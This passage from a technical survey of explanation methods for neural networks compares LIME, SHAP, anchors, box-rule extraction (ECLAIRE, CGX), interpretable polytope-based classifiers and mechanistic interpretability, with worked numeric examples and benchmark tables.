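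LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples random inputs around the one to explain, weights nearby samples more heavily, and fits a linear function to the model's outputs. The result depends on how widely the samples spread. For the strip model at (1, 1.5), a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives coefficients of about 1 and −1, like the gradient. A standard deviation of 1 gives 0.28 and −0.28, because many samples then fall beyond the line x₁ = x₂, where the slopes have the opposite signs. The fitted function is not guaranteed to match the model at any particular input. The fit from the narrower distribution, 1 + x₁ − x₂, gives (3, 0) a score of 4, but the model's score there is −2.

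SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each feature a share of the difference between an input's score and the average score. It fixes the features at their actual values one at a time, records how much each step changes the expected score, and averages the results over every order. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the strip model's average score is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 first adds 0.17, and then fixing x₂ = 1.5 adds 0.33. In the other order, each step adds 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives shares of 0.21 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂.

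SHAP's shares always add up to the gap, here 0.5, if the software computes them exactly. But they don't show how changing an input would affect the classification. For example, x₂ has a positive share, yet raising it from 1.5 to 2 turns the "yes" into a "no".

An anchor is a box rule that only has to hold for a chosen share of sampled inputs, such as 95 per cent. For the strip model, a box from 0.61 to 1.89 on both features meets that standard if the samples are spread evenly. Its area is 64 per cent larger than the largest fully valid box, but it includes inputs such as (0.65, 1.85), which the model classifies as "no". The 95 per cent is estimated from samples, and a different sampling distribution would change it.

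Prasanth and Sharma (2025) object in *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)* that LIME and SHAP provide surrogates rather than the model's own reasons. This objection fits LIME better than SHAP, whose shares can exactly answer a narrower question. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) object in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that anchors describe only the neighbourhood of one input. Joining the anchors of many inputs with OR would describe a whole class, but any anchor's box could contain errors.

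### Extracting box rules from a whole network

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most rule-extraction methods suit shallow networks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed their method, ECLAIRE, for deeper ones:

1. Run the training inputs through the network, and record its answers and the outputs of every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer, grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's outputs. Each path through the tree is a rule about hidden units, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at most 1.5, then class 1".
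3. For each of these rules, mark the training inputs that satisfy it, and grow a second tree that predicts the marks from the input features. Each path that ends in "satisfied" becomes a box rule for the same class.
4. Pool the box rules from all the layers. To classify an input, let all the rules it satisfies vote.

Two older methods, DeepRED and REM-D, replaced each condition on a hidden unit separately and then combined the replacements. If a rule has four conditions and each needs five box rules, this produces 5⁴ = 625 combinations. ECLAIRE replaces the whole rule at once, so its running time grows polynomially instead of exponentially. But ECLAIRE picks the class by a vote among its rules, so an input can satisfy a rule for one class and still be assigned to another. The result therefore isn't quite an OR of ANDs.

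*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaces the trees with column generation, the technique Lawless and Günlük used, and penalises both the number of rules and the number of conditions. Its method, CGX, first fits rules to the network's outputs alone. It then searches each hidden layer for patterns that predict where those rules disagree with the network, translates the patterns into conditions on the inputs, and keeps a new rule only if it raises fidelity.

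The table compares both methods with an ordinary decision tree fitted to the network's predictions. In the XOR task, inputs have ten features between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle-physics datasets.

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity, rules | CGX: fidelity, rules | Ordinary tree: fidelity, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87 | 92.4%, 3.6 | 53.0%, 1 |
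| Breast cancer, receptor status | 94.7%, 48 | 94.7%, 5.9 | 93.0%, 22 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.4%, 30 | 89.6%, 6.8 | 89.3%, 13 |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 396 | 91.5%, 7.4 | 85.4%, 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.6%, 1,485 | – | 94.1%, 151 |
| Letter recognition | 55.7%, 1,219 | – | 60.3%, 468 |

ECLAIRE clearly beats the ordinary tree only on XOR. A tree splits on one feature at a time, and neither of the two relevant features predicts the label alone, so no first split is useful. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE gains half a percentage point over the tree but uses ten times as many rules and takes 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. On the 26 letters, it does worse than the tree, although adding the input features as an extra layer raises its fidelity to 64.7 per cent.

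CGX solves XOR without using the hidden layers, so the tree failed because of its search, not because it ignored the network's internals. Hemker and colleagues also tested the use of hidden layers on other tasks in the table, where it added about one percentage point of fidelity or less. CGX's rules for XOR match the true labels 96.7 per cent of the time and the network's predictions 92.4 per cent of the time, so they describe the task better than they describe the network.

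These comparisons have some weaknesses. Hemker and colleagues' figures for ECLAIRE are nearly identical to those from 2021, so the two methods may have explained different trained networks. Hemker and colleagues also report a fidelity of 66.5 per cent and an accuracy of 84.9 per cent for ECLAIRE on the FICO credit data, but these figures are probably swapped, since the network itself was only just over 70 per cent accurate. CGX reached a fidelity of 92.4 per cent on the same data with about five rules. For tumour type, 91.3 per cent of the patients belong to one class, so always predicting that class might agree with the network about as often as any of these rules.

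Neither method guarantees anything about inputs outside the test data. RF-ProVe, the 2025 method described earlier, also produces boxes but adds a probabilistic guarantee. All three fit slanted boundaries poorly because they use boxes.

### Models that are readable from the start

A set of rules that agrees with a network on 92 per cent of inputs misdescribes it on the other 8 per cent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using a readable model. Such a model is its own description, so there is no gap in fidelity to measure. If a short list of rules closely matches a bank's network, the bank could use the list instead of the network.

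The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Convex Polytope Trees* (2020) describes this trade-off for decision trees, where larger trees and combinations of trees are more accurate but harder to read.

Hemker and colleagues also trained column-generation rules on the true labels, which allows a direct check. On the FICO credit data, about three rules were 70.6 per cent accurate, roughly the same as the network. On MAGIC, about five rules reached 82.7 per cent, while Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' network reached 86.3 per cent. For receptor status in breast cancer, the rules reached 92.0 per cent and the network 97.9 per cent. The accuracy lost by using readable rules therefore depends on the data. For credit the loss was close to zero, which agrees with the earlier finding that a single logistic regression could replace Sudjianto and colleagues' network.

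Regions with slanted faces can reduce the number of leaves a tree needs. Armandpour and Zhou build decision trees in which each node tests whether an input lies in a convex region. On points between two concentric circles, their tree needed two seven-sided regions, one for each circle. A tree that splits on single slanted lines needed 479 leaves to do about as well. On Connect4, a dataset of board-game positions, their tree was 81.2 per cent accurate with 4 leaves, compared with 78.3 per cent for an ordinary tree with 5,744. They compare their method only with other single trees, and the leaf counts don't include the faces of each region, each of which can combine all 126 Connect4 features.

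The regions are also not exactly polytopes. Each node tests a condition of the form

Σᵢ rᵢ ln(1 + exp(βᵢ·x)) ≤ c, with every rᵢ > 0

No term in the sum is negative, so each must be at most c, which gives one linear inequality per term. The region lies inside the polytope defined by those inequalities, but it has rounded corners whenever there is more than one term. Treating the region as that polytope therefore over-approximates it.

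Prasanth and Sharma's Geometric Mixture Classifier gives each class several linear functions, called planes. The score of class c is

s_c(x) = (1/α) log Σₘ exp(α z_cm(x))

where z_cm is the m-th plane of class c. As α grows, the score approaches the value of the class's highest plane. In that limit, a class wins wherever one of its planes is higher than every plane of every other class, so its region is a union of polytopes with at most one for each plane. To get the strip, give "yes" the constant plane 1 and "no" the planes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Then "yes" wins on one polytope and "no" on two. Prasanth and Sharma call the regions unions of halfspaces, but that holds only if the other classes have a single plane between them. They also stop training at a moderate α, so the actual boundaries curve slightly where planes meet.

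Across eight small datasets, the classifier was the most accurate method on two and 3.2 percentage points behind the best on another. For digits and the strongly curved datasets, it used random sines and cosines of the features, so its planes are no longer flat in terms of the original features. For irises, wines and breast cancer, it used the original features. It matched logistic regression on irises and beat it by about two percentage points on the other two. But these test sets are tiny, with about 30 flowers for irises.

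Two designs from 2026 scale further, but they give up polytopes as class regions. *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions* (Aldroubi, 2026) computes class probabilities from a sequence of gates, each with a value q between 0 and 1. The first class gets probability q₁, the second gets (1 − q₁)q₂, the third gets (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)q₃, and so on. For one image of a "7", the gate for "2" had a value of 0.31, the gate for "3" had 0.37 and the gate for "7" had 1, so the probability of "7" was 0.69 × 0.63 × 1 = 0.43. A user can see which other digits lowered that probability, but each gate is a neural network, so the reason for its value is hidden and the regions can have any shape. If simple shapes fit the data, they can replace the networks. On two concentric circles, a gate with four adjustable numbers was 98.9 per cent accurate, compared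 with 98.6 per cent for a network with 1,218.

Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, instead confine a hidden layer's outputs to a polytope that they describe by its corners. Each output is a weighted average of the corners, and a few training images illustrate each corner. This polytope contains the outputs for every class, so it isn't a decision region. In their large image models, though, the class scores are linear in the average corner weights, so each class's decision region is a convex polytope in the space of those weights. With 128 corners and 1,000 classes, each region can have up to 999 inequalities besides the limits on the weights themselves.

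| Readable or partly readable model | Data | Accuracy | Ordinary model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Mixture Classifier | Breast cancer (30 features) | 97.0% | 96.8% (boosted trees) |
| Geometric Mixture Classifier, with sines and cosines | Digits (64 pixels) | 96.3% | 98.1% (support vector machine) |
| Partition-of-unity network | CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 70.7% | 71.8% (network of similar size) |
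| Polytopal Neural Network | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.6% | 81.2% (same network without the constraint) |

The losses on photographs are small, but these models are also the least readable of the group. A second reply to Rudin's argument is that an auditor often has to explain a model somebody else has already chosen. A new readable model, however accurate, doesn't explain the decisions the old one made.

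### Explaining the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its answers. In the strip network at (1, 1.5), the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 0 and the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁) outputs 0.5. Only the second unit lowers the score, so deleting it would raise the score from 0.5 to 1. Knowing the polytope isn't enough to predict this, as the earlier pair of networks with the same strip showed.

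When a model has billions of units, researchers first have to decide which parts to study. Anthropic (2023) argued, as Black and colleagues had, that single neurons are a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to the features that sparse autoencoders produce. They now trace circuits, which are chains of features that influence one another and lead to an output.

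These methods work on far larger models than methods that list polytopes exactly. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* covers a model with eight billion parameters. Anthropic identified millions of concepts in its Claude Sonnet model, according to a summary in the forum discussion *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*.

Neurons have come back into favour in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's behaviour involves roughly as few feedforward neurons as autoencoder features, and they used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, if positive and negative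 activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

If most neurons have one main function, polytopes could be easier to read, because each on/off condition in an activation pattern concerns a single neuron. People may be able to say what "neuron 512 is on" means, even when the equivalent inequality on pixels or embeddings is unreadable. However, the list of conditions would be just as long, and the smooth units in many language models have no exact on/off boundary.

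Complete mechanistic explanations have proved difficult too. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team would put less effort into explaining networks fully and more into safety work that could bring results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence. The translations are almost the opposite of a polytope description. Anyone can read them, and they work on the largest models, but they come with no proof that they are correct.

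### The methods side by side

The last column gives the largest model in the experiments described so far, which may not be the limit of each method.

| Method | What it explains | Guarantee | Typical length | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One score's response to small changes | Exact within the linear region | One number per feature | Any network with known weights |
| LIME | One score | None | One weight per chosen feature | Any model that returns outputs |
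| SHAP | One score compared with the average | Shares add up if computed exactly | One number per feature | Any model that returns outputs |
| Anchors | One decision | Statistical | A few conditions | Any model that returns outputs |
| Nearest counterfactual (PICE) | One decision | Proven, given every linear region | One point | 3 layers of 7 units |
| Interval explanation | One decision | Proven | About 9 inequalities for 13 features | 1 layer of 50 units |
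| Exact polytopes | The whole network | Proven | Up to more than 100 million regions | 2 layers of 15 units |
| Approximate polytopes (PREMAP) | One class within a box of inputs | Containment proven, coverage estimated | 1 to more than 1,000 polytopes | 6 layers of 100 units |
| Polytopes fitted to feature maps | Most images of each class | None | 20 to 40 polytopes | Photograph classifiers |
| Box rules (ECLAIRE, CGX) | The whole network | None | 4 to 1,485 rules | 5 layers, 248 units in all |
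| Readable model | Itself | Exact, if read as written | 3 rules to hundreds of leaves | Not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoders and circuits | Internal features and their connections | None | Up to millions of features | Claude Sonnet |
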